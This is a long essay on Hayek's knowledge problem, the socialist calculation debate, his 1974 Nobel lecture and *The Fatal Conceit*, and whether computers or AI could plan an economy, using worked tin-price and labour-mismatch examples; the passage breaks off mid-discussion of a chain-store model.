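# Hayek's pretence of knowledge and the limits of central expertise

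## Why Hayek thought no planner could know enough

Under central planning, one authority directs a whole economy according to a single plan. It decides how much steel the country makes and which factories receive it, whereas a market economy leaves such choices to many separate firms and households. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist who taught in London and Chicago, argued that no authority could make these decisions well because the knowledge they require is scattered in fragments among millions of people, and nobody can gather it in one place. Economists call such knowledge "dispersed" and the difficulty of using it well "the knowledge problem". In 1974, when he received the Nobel prize in economics, Hayek widened the argument into a warning against experts who claim to know more about complex systems than anyone can. People now invoke his argument in disputes about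 artificial intelligence, sometimes on opposite sides.

Hayek accepted planning but disputed who should do it. Anyone who runs a firm plans, and in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described competition itself as planning by many separate persons. His view of who should plan grew out of the calculation debate, a long argument among economists over whether a socialist economy could allocate its resources rationally.

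Ludwig von Mises, an older economist in Vienna, opened that debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He granted that a socialist state might know exactly what its citizens wanted, and that consumer goods would still have rates of exchange because people could swap them, such as cigars for cigarettes. But the state would own every mine and machine. Nobody would buy or sell these capital goods, so they would have no prices, and planners could not compare one method of production with another. Mises gave the example of a proposed railway. Planners could list the labour, iron and coal it would use and the transport effort it would save, but they would have no common unit for comparing the two lists. Hours of labour, the unit Friedrich Engels had suggested, would not work. Two goods may each take ten hours, counting the labour in their materials, while one uses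 twice as much of a scarce raw material. A planner who counted only hours would miss this difference.

### A board that imitates the market

Some socialists accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need a market in capital goods to find them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), and Abba Lerner developed the best-known version of this position, known as market socialism. The government would own the major industries, and a central planning board would set prices (Econlib, *Oskar Ryszard Lange*).

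Hayek reviewed the scheme in 1940, in the last of three essays that he reprinted as *Socialist Calculation*. Under the scheme, consumers spend their incomes as they like and workers choose their jobs, with ordinary markets setting the prices and wages. The board publishes a list of prices for everything else. Managers of state firms must treat these prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as possible, and expand output until marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. The board then raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything that piles up. Murray Rothbard, writing for the Mises Institute, credits this trial-and-error method to the American economist Fred M. Taylor.

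In a simple example, users want 100 − 2p units of tin at a price of p. Each additional unit costs the mines a little more than the last, so that managers who follow the marginal-cost rule produce 3p units. The board knows neither formula and just tries different prices.

| Price the board announces | Tin that users want | Tin that mines produce | What the board does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 30 | raises the price |
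| 25 | 50 | 75 | lowers the price |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | leaves it alone |

Now a mine closes, and the remaining mines produce only 2p units at any price p. At a price of 20, users still want 60 units but get only 40. The board sees the shortage and raises the price until it reaches 25, where users want 50 units and the mines supply them. Tin users have cut their consumption by ten units without anyone telling them about the mine.

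Lange thought this would work even if the board started from random prices. He proposed, with some irony, that the future planning board put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem. By 1940 many economists believed the socialists had won the debate. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange suggested that computers could now do the work.

### Who holds the facts

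A reader of the tin example can see both formulas, but nobody in the tin trade can. A canning firm has some idea what it would do if tin cost more, a mine manager knows the state of the pumps, and the formulas add up thousands of such facts. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), Hayek complained that economists habitually ignored how scattered this knowledge is. They showed that a market reaches equilibrium, the state in which everyone's plans fit together, by supposing that everyone already knew whatever was relevant to their decisions. People who know all that are in equilibrium by definition, so the demonstration was circular. He thought economists needed to explain how people who each hold a fragment of the knowledge come to act as if someone had put the fragments together. Hayek called this the problem of the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division of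 labour.

In 1945 Hayek argued that planners could not know enough to work out the best plan. If one mind had all the facts about wants and resources, the best plan would follow by logic. Joseph Schumpeter had reasoned in a similar way when he argued that consumers, in valuing goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that one fact implies another only for a mind that knows both, and that no single mind knows all the relevant facts.

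In a 1935 essay, Hayek described what a central planning authority would have to know and calculate. It would have to list each machine individually, since a machine's usefulness depends on its wear and location, and know what consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices. It would then have to solve hundreds of thousands of simultaneous equations at every moment, which Hayek thought nobody could do in a lifetime. The arithmetic has become far easier since then, but gathering the knowledge is still hard, because much of what an engineer knows is a technique for finding solutions when circumstances change, not a set of ready-made facts. This is close to what Michael Polanyi later called tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled action but cannot fully put into words.

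Some knowledge can be centralised effectively, which limits Hayek's argument. He conceded in 1945 that a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though someone must first choose the experts. Where a decision depends on general rules, such as the temperature at which tin melts, he gives no reason to prefer dispersed judgment to a good laboratory.

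Hayek's argument concerns knowledge of what he called the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers have empty journeys to fill, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Planners cannot receive such facts as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. An official table may list sixty units of tin without distinguishing ingots at the cannery gate from ore on a ship three weeks away, a difference that matters greatly to the cannery.

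These circumstances also change quickly. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because of change, and that planners underrate change because they look at totals. National output of tin may hardly move from month to month, but it holds steady because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver. This part of the argument depends on how quickly conditions actually change. Hayek admitted in 1940 that if they stayed nearly constant, Lange's trial and error would not be so unreasonable.

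People on the spot have the local facts but lack the distant ones. Hayek's last premise is that prices give them just enough of the distant information. His own example was tin, and the numbers above fit it, except that buyers and sellers now bid the price up from 20 to 25 and no board announces it. Hayek found it significant that users need not know why tin has become scarce. Suppose that no mine closes, but a new industry appears and takes 25 units whatever the price. The price again settles at 25. The mines now produce 75 units, of which the new industry takes 25, again leaving 50 for the old users. The old users respond correctly to either event without knowing about it.

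### Why Hayek thought the board would do worse

The tin example so far favours neither the board nor the market, since both arrive at 25. Hayek's replies to Lange are about what the example leaves out.

The board's first disadvantage is that it is slower than the market. Traders can change a price as soon as they learn of the closure, while the board must wait for reports, check them, settle contradictions and publish a new list. Suppose it revises prices every three months and, being careful, raises the price by a tenth of whatever shortage it sees. The price moves from 20 to 22, then to 23.2, then to 23.9, and after nine months it has still not reached 25. To go straight to 25, the board would need to know how strongly users and mines respond to price, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Meanwhile some users cannot get tin at the official price however badly they need it.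 Hayek called the size of this disadvantage a matter of practical judgment. He did not measure it, and said only that he found it hard to believe anyone would doubt it was very great.

The board must also price goods by category. A sudden local scarcity could not affect the price until officials changed it, so no manager would find it worthwhile to pay extra to relieve it quickly. Many goods, such as ships, buildings and heavy machinery, fit no category because they are mostly one-off products made under special contracts. The board would have no shortage or surplus to observe, so it would have to examine the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer for each contract. This seems the most damaging of the practical objections, because a socialist government would take over these heavy industries first.

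A deeper objection is that the supply formula of 3p depends on the cheapest mining method found so far. Hayek stressed that people have to discover such methods, sometimes almost from day to day, and that the discoverer is often not the person in charge of the existing plant. In a competitive market, an outsider with a cheaper method can, at their own risk, undercut the established firms, whereas under Lange's scheme the outsider must first persuade the board that the price should come down.

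The managers' position makes this worse. A manager has to show the board that costs were as low as they could have been, so the board must judge what the manager might have done as well as what the manager did. H. D. Dickinson, who published a similar scheme in 1939, proposed to treat losses as a sign of failure but profits as only sometimes a sign of success. Hayek argued that sensible managers under such a rule will avoid risk and keep good records. Part of this applies equally to large private companies, whose salaried managers risk other people's capital and answer to a distant head office. But a private company's rivals can act on a different judgment without its permission.

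### How much prices can carry

Hayek described the price system in words, as a kind of telecommunications network. Leonid Hurwicz, a Russian-born American economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2007, gave this description a mathematical form. He treated both markets and plans as systems of messages. Each participant starts out knowing only their own circumstances and sends messages, and a rule turns every possible collection of messages into an outcome. Economists can then ask how many numbers people must exchange to settle on an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

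Suppose N people trade L goods. In a competitive market, the messages are the L − 1 relative prices and each person's trades. A person's budget fixes one of their trades once the others are known, and the last person's trades follow from everybody else's, which leaves N(L − 1) numbers to communicate. If three people trade tin for money, those numbers are one price and two quantities. Hurwicz and later theorists proved that, under certain conditions, no system in which people start with private knowledge can reliably reach efficient outcomes by communicating fewer numbers. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result from pure exchange to economies with production.

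The conditions are demanding. People must take prices as given, their trades must not affect bystanders, and production must be convex, which rules out industries whose unit costs keep falling as they grow. (Hayek, reviewing Lange, set falling costs aside as a subject for a separate article.) The theorem also counts only the messages needed to confirm an efficient outcome once people have reached it, and does not cover how long they take to get there. It favours prices over detailed reports to the centre, whoever sets the prices. It therefore helps Lange as much as Hayek, since Lange's board sends out the same prices and gets back the same quantities.

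In 1972 Hurwicz identified a more serious problem for planners, which is that people often do better by lying. He called a system incentive-compatible when each participant does best by telling the truth. The Irish Times gave a simple example in its report on the 2007 prize. A seller who could profitably charge $150 asks for $200, a buyer who would pay $170 offers $100, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both. Hurwicz proved that when there are a limited number of traders, each free to walk away, no incentive-compatible system can guarantee efficient outcomes.

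The tin board is open to this trick. Lange seems to have had national trusts in mind, and Dickinson wanted to pay managers bonuses, so suppose one trust runs all the mines and its managers' pay rises with its profit. If the managers obey the marginal-cost rule, the trust sells 60 units at 20 and makes a profit of 600 after costs of 600. If they act as though a mine had closed and offer only 2p units at price p, the board sees a shortage and raises the price to 25. The trust then sells 50 units for 1,250, at a cost of about 417, and makes a profit of about 833. Hayek's argument did not rely on such behaviour, and he was willing to assume that socialist managers would be as capable and as keen to cut costs as the average capitalist.

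Private monopolists can also misreport what they know, so this argument favours having many competing sellers more than it favours private ownership. A planner can also do something about the problem. Later theorists showed that a designer can concentrate on systems in which truthful reporting is each person's best choice. *Mechanism design theory* (2007) calls this result the revelation principle, and governments now use such systems in auctions and regulation. To get truthful reports, the designer usually has to spend money or accept some loss of efficiency.

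In their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found that prices cannot reveal everything traders learn if learning costs money, even if nobody lies. Suppose a trader pays 150 for a survey and learns that a tin mine is about to close. If she can buy 40 units at 20 and sell them at 25, she makes 200, which more than covers the survey. But if her first order alerts the whole market and the price jumps to 25 at once, she makes nothing on the trade and loses the 150. Traders who foresee this will not pay for surveys, so the price will not reflect the news about the mine, and a survey would become profitable again. A price that reveals everything therefore cannot last. Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the paradox by adding noise, random movements in supply that stop onlookers from telling whether a price has risen because of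 somebody's research or by chance. People then pay for research up to the point where the gain matches the cost, and the price reveals part of what they learn, with less revealed when research is more expensive.

The paradox refutes the idea that a price sums up everything traders know. Hayek made a weaker claim, that people's adjustments to prices are probably never perfect and that the marvel is that they move in the right direction at all. But he may have gone too far in saying that the cause of a scarcity does not matter. A cannery deciding how much tin to use this week can ignore the cause. A company deciding whether to open a new mine needs to know whether the current price reflects a permanent closure or a short strike, and it cannot learn that from the price. Hayek made much the same point against Lange when he argued that almost every decision about how to produce depends on expectations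 of the future.

Prices can also mislead by leaving out costs. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. If each unit of tin does 5 worth of damage to a river and the mines do not pay for it, the market still settles at a price of 20, with users taking 60 units. If the mines paid, the price would be 23 and users would take 54. Every user has responded sensibly to the price, yet together they use six units too many. Mises described a version of this problem in 1920. He wrote that someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through lost tourist traffic. He did not consider this a great difficulty, since people can weigh beauty or health directly. That is easier for one person looking at one waterfall than for thousands of strangers along a river. A tax of 5 per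 unit would correct the tin price, and users would again need to know only that price, but some authority would have to find out that the damage is 5.

### The Austrian reply

Austrian economists, who follow Mises and Hayek, think most of this testing misses the point. A contributor to Liberty Fund (2017) argues that the knowledge Hayek meant disappeared when theorists such as Hurwicz and Stiglitz translated it into models of information. In those models, each person already has some private facts, and the only question is how to transmit them. Lynne Kiesling, in *AI and Economic Calculation* on the blog Knowledge Problem, describes this as the difference between data and knowledge, which she takes to include interpretation and judgment.

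In the tin example, the formula predicts that users will give up ten units when the price rises from 20 to 25. But the economist Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist, that users of tin do not know how much they could save until scarcity forces them to experiment. Before the mine closed, even honest users could not have reported the ten-unit saving, because they had not yet discovered it.

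Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, developed this into a criticism of both planners and some of Hayek's defenders. He argued that prices are an exact guide to action only when markets are already in equilibrium, and that to assume equilibrium is to assume that someone has solved the knowledge problem. He emphasised wrong prices instead. When people have failed to coordinate, somebody can buy cheap and sell dear, and the prospect of profit draws attention to a mistake that nobody had noticed. A planner can search only for information that he knows he lacks. He may, for example, hunt for a telephone number without realising that the person he wants to call is in the room.

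This is a good objection to treating knowledge as a stock that planners could collect if they spent enough, but it applies only partly to Lange's board. When the board raises the price to 25, canneries will experiment with less tin, just as they would in a market. But the board has no outsider who thinks the official price is wrong and can bet on it. The Austrians have not been able to say how reliably such people turn up. Kirzner admitted that economists know very little about how people notice profit opportunities, and Hayek had said in 1937 that they were "pretty much in the dark" about how people come to learn what they need. Caldwell (2016), in *F. A. Hayek and the economic calculus*, found that Hayek kept trying to build a formal theory of the market process into the early 1960s and never completed one.

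## What experts cannot know about complex systems

Hayek's case against central planning rested on the limits of what a planner can find out about other people's circumstances. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he concluded that economists like himself, who study the market from outside, face the same limits.

Hayek wrote his Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge", in about two weeks on a trip to Japan and drew mostly on ideas he had already published, according to *Hayek's Nobel* (Caldwell, 2016). At the Nobel banquet, he said he would have advised against creating an economics prize because it gives one person an authority that nobody in economics ought to have. He shared the award with Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who wanted wage and price controls and petrol rationing to deal with the inflation of the time. Hayek thought that only a temporary rise in unemployment would bring inflation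 down.

### How a false theory can have better evidence

In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) blamed the inflation of the time on policies that most economists had recommended. He traced their error to scientism, his word for the uncritical use of the methods of physics in fields they do not fit. Physicists can usually measure whatever their theory treats as important, but a market depends on the circumstances of millions of people, most of which nobody can measure. Economists who want to look scientific therefore treat what they can measure as what matters, and may end up with better evidence for a false theory than for a true one.

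The false theory Hayek had in mind links total employment to total spending. It holds that when households, firms and the government together spend more, firms sell more and hire more workers, so a government can keep everyone in work by keeping total spending high enough. Governments publish figures for both, and the two tend to move together. Hayek conceded that this was probably the only explanation of mass unemployment with strong quantitative evidence behind it, but he still called it fundamentally false.

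Hayek's own explanation of unemployment was that workers' trades don match the demand for labour. Suppose 100 people want work and firms have 100 vacancies. Eighty of the people are builders and 20 are nurses, but 20 of the vacancies are for builders and 80 are for nurses. Unless people retrain, firms can fill only 40 posts. Hayek expected wages to correct this. Pay would rise for nurses and fall for builders until enough people changed trade, unless monopolies or governments kept wages from changing.

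Suppose the government spends more on construction, and building firms open another 60 posts. Every builder finds work, as the spending theory predicts. But Hayek argued that such jobs last only while the money supply keeps growing, and perhaps only while it grows faster and faster. Meanwhile, the builders have no reason to become nurses, and they are out of work again once inflation stops accelerating.

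To quantify this account, an economist would have to know what builders and nurses would earn if demand equalled supply in every trade. Those wages depend on particular facts, and each person in the market knows only some of them. Hayek could therefore describe a mechanism that people could check against everyday experience, but he could not put numbers on it.

### Organized complexity and the ball game

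Hayek took his account of why economics differs from physics partly from Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948) uses billiards as an illustration. Physicists can predict the path of one ball, and with more effort two or three, but ten or fifteen are too much work. With millions of balls on an enormous table, the problem becomes easier again, because physicists can use statistics to calculate how many will hit a stretch of rail each second. Life insurance companies use the same method to forecast how many customers will die without knowing which ones. Weaver called this kind of problem disorganized complexity. The averages hold because the balls move haphazardly, and they fail if somebody lines the balls up and sends them along parallel paths.

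In organized complexity, the behaviour of the whole depends on how its many different parts are connected, so averages are not enough to predict it. Weaver's examples included ageing, the workings of a gene and the price of wheat. In a very small case, 80 builders and 20 nurses are looking for work, and firms have 100 vacancies. Firms can hire all 100 people if 80 of the vacancies are for builders and 20 are for nurses, but only 40 people if those numbers are reversed.

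Hayek argued that a scientist needs information about every element of a complex system to predict a particular event in it. Without that information, the scientist can make only a pattern prediction, which gives the general kind of outcome. Hayek compared this to watching a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one this is and what sort of moves to expect, but can't predict the result, because it depends on the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles from moment to moment, which no spectator can find out. Likewise, anyone can predict that closing a tin mine will raise the price of tin and make users economise, but nobody can collect all the facts about how every mine and user would respond, which they would need to predict the exact price.

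Hayek thought mathematics was useful in economics. Algebra can describe a pattern even when nobody can fill in the numbers, and he doubted that economists could have understood how markets fit together without it. But he objected to the search for the numbers. Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of mathematical economics, had thought it absurd to think anyone could collect all the data, and Hayek added that Spanish theologians of the sixteenth century believed only God could know the mathematical price. For Hayek, the obstacle was finding the facts. If somebody could find them, he said, modern computers should make it easy to put them into the formulas and derive a prediction. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2024), a free-market think tank in London, takes the lecture to be about keeping science in its proper place, which seems right.

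Weaver was more hopeful, and expected science to learn to deal with organized complexity within fifty years, with the help of computers and multidisciplinary teams. During the war, such teams had worked out how to run convoys across the Atlantic, even taking account of tired or bored lookouts. They got useful answers, presumably without predicting each submarine attack. Hayek's contrast between predicting particular events and predicting patterns leaves little room for cases like this, where experts know too little to forecast what will happen but enough to recommend one course over another.

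In his remark about computers, Hayek also assumes that somebody already has the right formulas. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of his method, distinguishes missing data from an incomplete theory. If economists have left an important variable out of a model, no amount of data will make its predictions precise. Both problems occur in every science to some extent, so there is no sharp line between physics and economics, as Hayek had accepted in earlier essays. Whether an expert is pretending to knowledge therefore depends on the particular claim, not just on the subject.

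### Hayek's theory under his own test

Hayek said that his account of unemployment could prove false, for example if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and no unemployment followed. But later in the lecture he said that economists cannot test statistically whether distorted prices and wages cause unemployment, because they cannot know what the undistorted ones would be. An economist of the kind he was criticising could fairly object that almost anyone could defend a favourite theory as Hayek does, by rejecting a theory supported by statistics, preferring one that by his own account cannot be, and attributing the lack of statistics to the subject.

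The best reply, which draws on *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, is that it is unreasonable to demand a single decisive test of Hayek's theory, because people in any science can save a theory from an awkward observation by blaming the measurements or some disturbance. His theory still has content because it rules something out. If a government permanently raised employment through higher spending, without accelerating inflation, that would count against it.

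By this standard, the events of the 1970s supported Hayek, but they supported a rival explanation equally well. In *Inflation and Unemployment*, his Nobel lecture two years after Hayek's, Milton Friedman (1976) described how economists had given up the idea that a country can keep unemployment low by accepting steady inflation. They had come to think that the benefit disappears once people expect the inflation. This explanation relies on expectations, not on Hayek's mismatch between workers and jobs. The episode also weakens Hayek's complaint about measurement, since figures on prices and jobs helped discredit the policy he opposed.

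Economists may not have been as foolish as Hayek and Friedman suggested. Forder argues in *Friedman's Nobel lecture reconsidered* that orthodox economists of the time did not believe in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and that very few recommended inflation because of one. Forder is criticising Friedman, but the argument also casts doubt on Hayek's view that a single correlation misled the profession.

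Economists have since measured something close to what Hayek described. *Measuring Mismatch in the U.S. Labor Market* (Şahin, Song and colleagues) compares where unemployed people look for work with where an imaginary planner would send them, given the vacancies. In the example above, that is the difference between 40 hires and 100, although the paper's model also allows for the time a job search takes. *Mismatch Unemployment* (Şahin, Song and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the rise in US unemployment around the 2008 financial crisis and found that mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise.

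A follower of Hayek could answer that the study counts only the jobs that firms advertise at existing wages. If wages are too high, firms advertise fewer jobs, and the result looks like a general lack of demand. This point is reasonable, but it revives the original complaint, because it is hard to see what figures a follower of Hayek would accept instead. Hayek's warning about measurement is more convincing than his example. The warning gives economists a reason to distrust a theory that rests on one correlation, but it does not give them a reason to believe the unmeasured alternative.

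### Gardeners and foresters

Hayek thought overconfidence was more dangerous in social matters than in physics, where a failed attempt at the impossible may still produce some new insight. People who believe experts can steer society are likely to give some authority new coercive powers, and using those powers can disrupt markets and customs that work without anyone fully understanding them. Hayek ended by contrasting the craftsman, who shapes an object to a design, with the gardener, who provides the conditions in which plants grow.

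The comparison to gardening leaves open how much to intervene. Gardeners prune and water, and a central bank has to choose some policy, even if that is to hold the money supply steady. Caldwell reports that about six months after the lecture, Hayek accepted that governments should respond to a severe deflation, with falling prices and high unemployment, by expanding the economy. Someone would then have to decide when a deflation is severe enough, using the kind of totals that Hayek distrusted.

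A good gardener also knows the soil, and three accounts of such knowledge are easy to confuse. Hayek's facts of time and place are often easy to put into words. A shipper who knows that a steamer will leave half empty can say so in a sentence, but this information is useful to only a few people and only until the ship sails.

Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on than news of local circumstances. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the example of riding a bicycle in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and how sharp the curve must be depends on the lean and the speed. Physicists can write down the formula, but most cyclists have never heard of it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Unlike local news, this skill works in any town and lasts for years. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that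 Hayek did not treat tacit knowledge as a separate category, since people can have a tacit grasp both of general rules and of the circumstances in which they apply.

The American political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word metis for the practical knowledge people gain by working in a particular place. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he cited the advice Native Americans gave settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Anyone can repeat this rule, and it holds year after year, but it depends on long acquaintance with the local spring. Much other metis, such as a harbour pilot's, is harder to put into words. People can share news of a steamer by telephone, but they cannot teach someone to cycle that way. Claims that AI can capture tacit knowledge therefore need different evidence from claims that it can collect market data.

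Scott's best-known case is scientific forestry in Prussia and Saxony. From the late eighteenth century, officials who wanted a steady income from timber replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. Inspectors could count the trees easily, and the first crop grew very well on soil that the old forest had enriched. Growth declined only with the second planting, about a century after the experiment began. Scott quotes an estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. By clearing the undergrowth and dead wood, foresters had removed much of the life that kept the soil fertile. They later tried to restore some of it with nesting boxes and ant colonies.

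The foresters made the mistake Hayek described by measuring timber and ignoring the rest of the forest. But Scott argued that large-scale capitalism also loses local knowledge, because it standardises goods and reduces differences in quality to differences in price, so he did not conclude that markets are the remedy. A company's simplifications, unlike a state's, have to make a profit, but rows of spruce were profitable for decades. A defender of markets might reply that a private owner ruins only his own forest while his neighbours try something else. This advantage is real, but it is weaker when trees take eighty years to mature and the planters' grandchildren bear the losses.

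### *The Fatal Conceit*

If people should tend social rules as a gardener tends plants, it matters where the rules came from. Hayek addressed this in his last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). The book is about what he called the extended order, the cooperation of strangers through markets and inherited rules that nobody designed. Human instincts developed in small groups whose members knew one another. Trade with strangers depends on other habits, such as keeping contracts and respecting property. People often resent these habits because they cannot see the distant benefits.

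Hayek believed that these habits spread through selection among groups. Some groups happened to adopt rules that helped them produce more, and they prospered and grew at the expense of others. Alan Ebenstein, in *The Fatal Deceit*, describes this as competition between whole societies, modelled on competition in the market. People could therefore benefit from a rule without knowing why it worked. Hayek's "fatal conceit" is the belief that people can use reason to design whatever society they wish, which he called constructivist rationalism.

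Foster (1995), in *Market Fetishism and the Attack on Social Reason*, called the book one of the sharpest attacks ever made on the idea that reason can usefully shape human affairs. This goes too far, since Hayek accepted that people could criticise and improve particular rules while leaving most of the others in place. He was also willing to design institutions himself, and in 1979 he proposed a legislative chamber of a kind that no society had evolved. Each age group would elect members to it once, in the year the voters turned 45, for 15-year terms.

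A more serious objection is that bad rules can survive too. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and groups have often spread by conquest. Hayek denied in the book that surviving traditions are necessarily good, and remarked that cockroaches have survived too. He claimed only that without the traditions of property and contract, people could not sustain the extended order or feed the present population. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle most of what people disagree about, such as how high taxes should be or what a factory may put into a river. Welfare states have also survived in some of the richest countries, but Hayek did not defer to them for that reason.

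It is also doubtful that selection among groups could favour the right rules. Suppose that each villager who keeps promises to outsiders gives up 2 but brings in trade worth 5, which all 100 villagers share equally. If everyone keeps promises, each is better off by 3. If one villager cheats, he gains 4.95 while each of the others gains 2.95. Others will be tempted to copy him, and the rule may collapse long before the village can outgrow its neighbours.

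Villagers can prevent this by refusing to deal with known cheats, so that cheats lose more than they gain. Selection among groups could then operate on rules that people already enforce, but it may still be slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated its speed from records of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea, and concluded that it could not explain cultural changes that took less than 500 to 1,000 years. Hayek could reply that groups also imitate successful neighbours, which is much faster. But people who copy a neighbour's rule because it seems to work are using their reason, if only in a limited way.

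### Who wrote the book

Hayek fell ill around August 1985 and did no more work on *The Fatal Conceit*, which the philosopher W. W. Bartley edited for publication. Jeffrey Friedman, Bartley's research assistant in 1986, later revealed that passages he had written about Foucault, Marcuse and Habermas appeared word for word in the book. In *Did Hayek Write His Last Book?*, Gordon (1998) agreed that an alert Hayek would not have adopted them unchanged, but thought that the wider claim about the book's authorship needed investigation.

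Ebenstein investigated it using papers that Hayek's secretary, Charlotte Cubitt, had deposited at the Hoover Institution in 2003. In his article in the magazine Liberty (2005), he reported that Bartley had rearranged chapters, rewritten many sentences and inserted paragraphs by the manuscript's reviewers. In December 1986 Hayek asked Bartley not to publish this version while Hayek was alive, and to put both their names on it when it appeared. According to Cubitt, Hayek hardly recognised the finished book. But he also told Bartley and others that the changes were improvements, and he eventually agreed to publication.

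Some of the book is certainly Hayek's, including its severe attack on Aristotle, who had thought that an ordered state could be no larger than the reach of a herald's voice. Two typed drafts of this section survive in the Hoover archive, one with a note in Hayek's handwriting, and both closely match the printed argument. A reviewer who knew the early manuscripts wrote in *Hayek and the Forces of History* that they already contained the central ideas. Ebenstein is more doubtful about the book's call for an "evolutionary epistemology", a favourite phrase of Bartley's. The theory of selection among groups does not depend on Bartley's editing, because Hayek had set it out in a 1978 lecture and published it the following year.

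## Whether computers and AI could plan an economy

Hayek said in 1974 that computers would make it easy to use the facts about an economy if anyone could find them. Oskar Lange had been more hopeful in a 1967 essay. He wrote that if he were answering Hayek again, he would put the equations of supply and demand on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device.

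Lange also thought a computer would do less damage while finding the right prices, because it could work through the wrong ones without anyone trading at them. In a market, people trade at wrong prices along the way. Firms expand too much and then cut back, and every change in price makes some groups richer and others poorer.

He would have kept some role for markets. Consumers would still buy goods in shops, and planners would have to check their forecasts against actual sales. He also accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. He wanted planning mainly for long-term investment, because prices reflect present conditions, and a big investment changes those conditions. He pointed out that people wanted television sets only once there was a television industry. Planners would choose a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, and calculate shadow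 prices, which measure how much one more unit of each scarce resource would contribute to that goal.

Lange's computer deals with only one of the four obstacles planners face, which is computing the plan. They also have to collect the facts that go into it, get people to report those facts truthfully, and discover facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether a new product will sell.

### Computing the plan

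The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell published a scheme for computerised planning in 1993. It calculates in physical quantities and hours of labour instead of money, and its main task is to account for goods used up in making other goods.

Suppose the public wants 98 tonnes of steel. Making a tonne of steel takes 0.1 tonnes of tin, and making a tonne of tin takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. A computer can start with the 98 tonnes of steel, add the 9.8 tonnes of tin needed to make it, then add the 1.96 tonnes of steel needed to make the tin, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals approach 100 tonnes of steel and 10 tonnes of tin.

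Real economies have millions of products, but most are made directly from only a few of the others, so a computer can skip most of the possible combinations. Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, presented an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to N log N, where N measures the complexity of the economy. Doubling the number of products from one million to two million would slightly more than double the running time, whereas the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations would take eight times as long. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran a similar calculation for a simplified network of 2,600 sectors in about eight milliseconds.

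Hayek's 1935 objection that planning would require solving too many equations has lost most of its force. But someone still has to supply the computer with data, such as how much tin goes into steel and how much steel the public wants.

### Planning inside companies

Large companies already collect facts of this kind, and some socialists see them as a model for planning an economy. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski made the best-known version of this argument in their 2019 book *The People's Republic of Walmart*. Walmart is bigger than many national economies, and its managers allocate goods internally by plan. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its computers were generating restocking orders for each store, and staff at headquarters chose what every store would sell.

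Governments have had less success. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962. They never built it, partly because it would have cost the equivalent of more than a trillion dollars today. Chile's socialist government began trying to run its industries with the help of telex machines in 1971, but the 1973 coup ended the experiment. Neither case is much of a test of computer planning, because the Soviet network never ran and Chile's system had little time to work.

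The usual reply to the Walmart argument is that the company plans using prices it did not set. It knows what a lorry costs because other firms also buy lorries, and it loses customers if it stocks the wrong things. Murray Rothbard argued in 1962 that a firm which took over every stage of production would have no outside prices left, so it could no longer tell which of its activities made a profit. Walmart is good evidence that a central office can collect and use sales data from thousands of places, but not that it could do so if there were no other companies.

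### When local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go further than the Walmart argument and ask what happens to Hayek's case if AI can capture what people on the spot know. A local shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find this in the sales records. AI can also learn some skills from recordings of experts at work. Polanyi thought theory could never replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well, but it doubts that a bank manager's feel for a nervous borrower is the same sort of thing.

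The model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Either the headquarters owns the shops and ovens, or each manager owns their own. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Managers will make that effort only if they expect to share in the gains, and their share depends on what they could earn if negotiations with the headquarters broke down.

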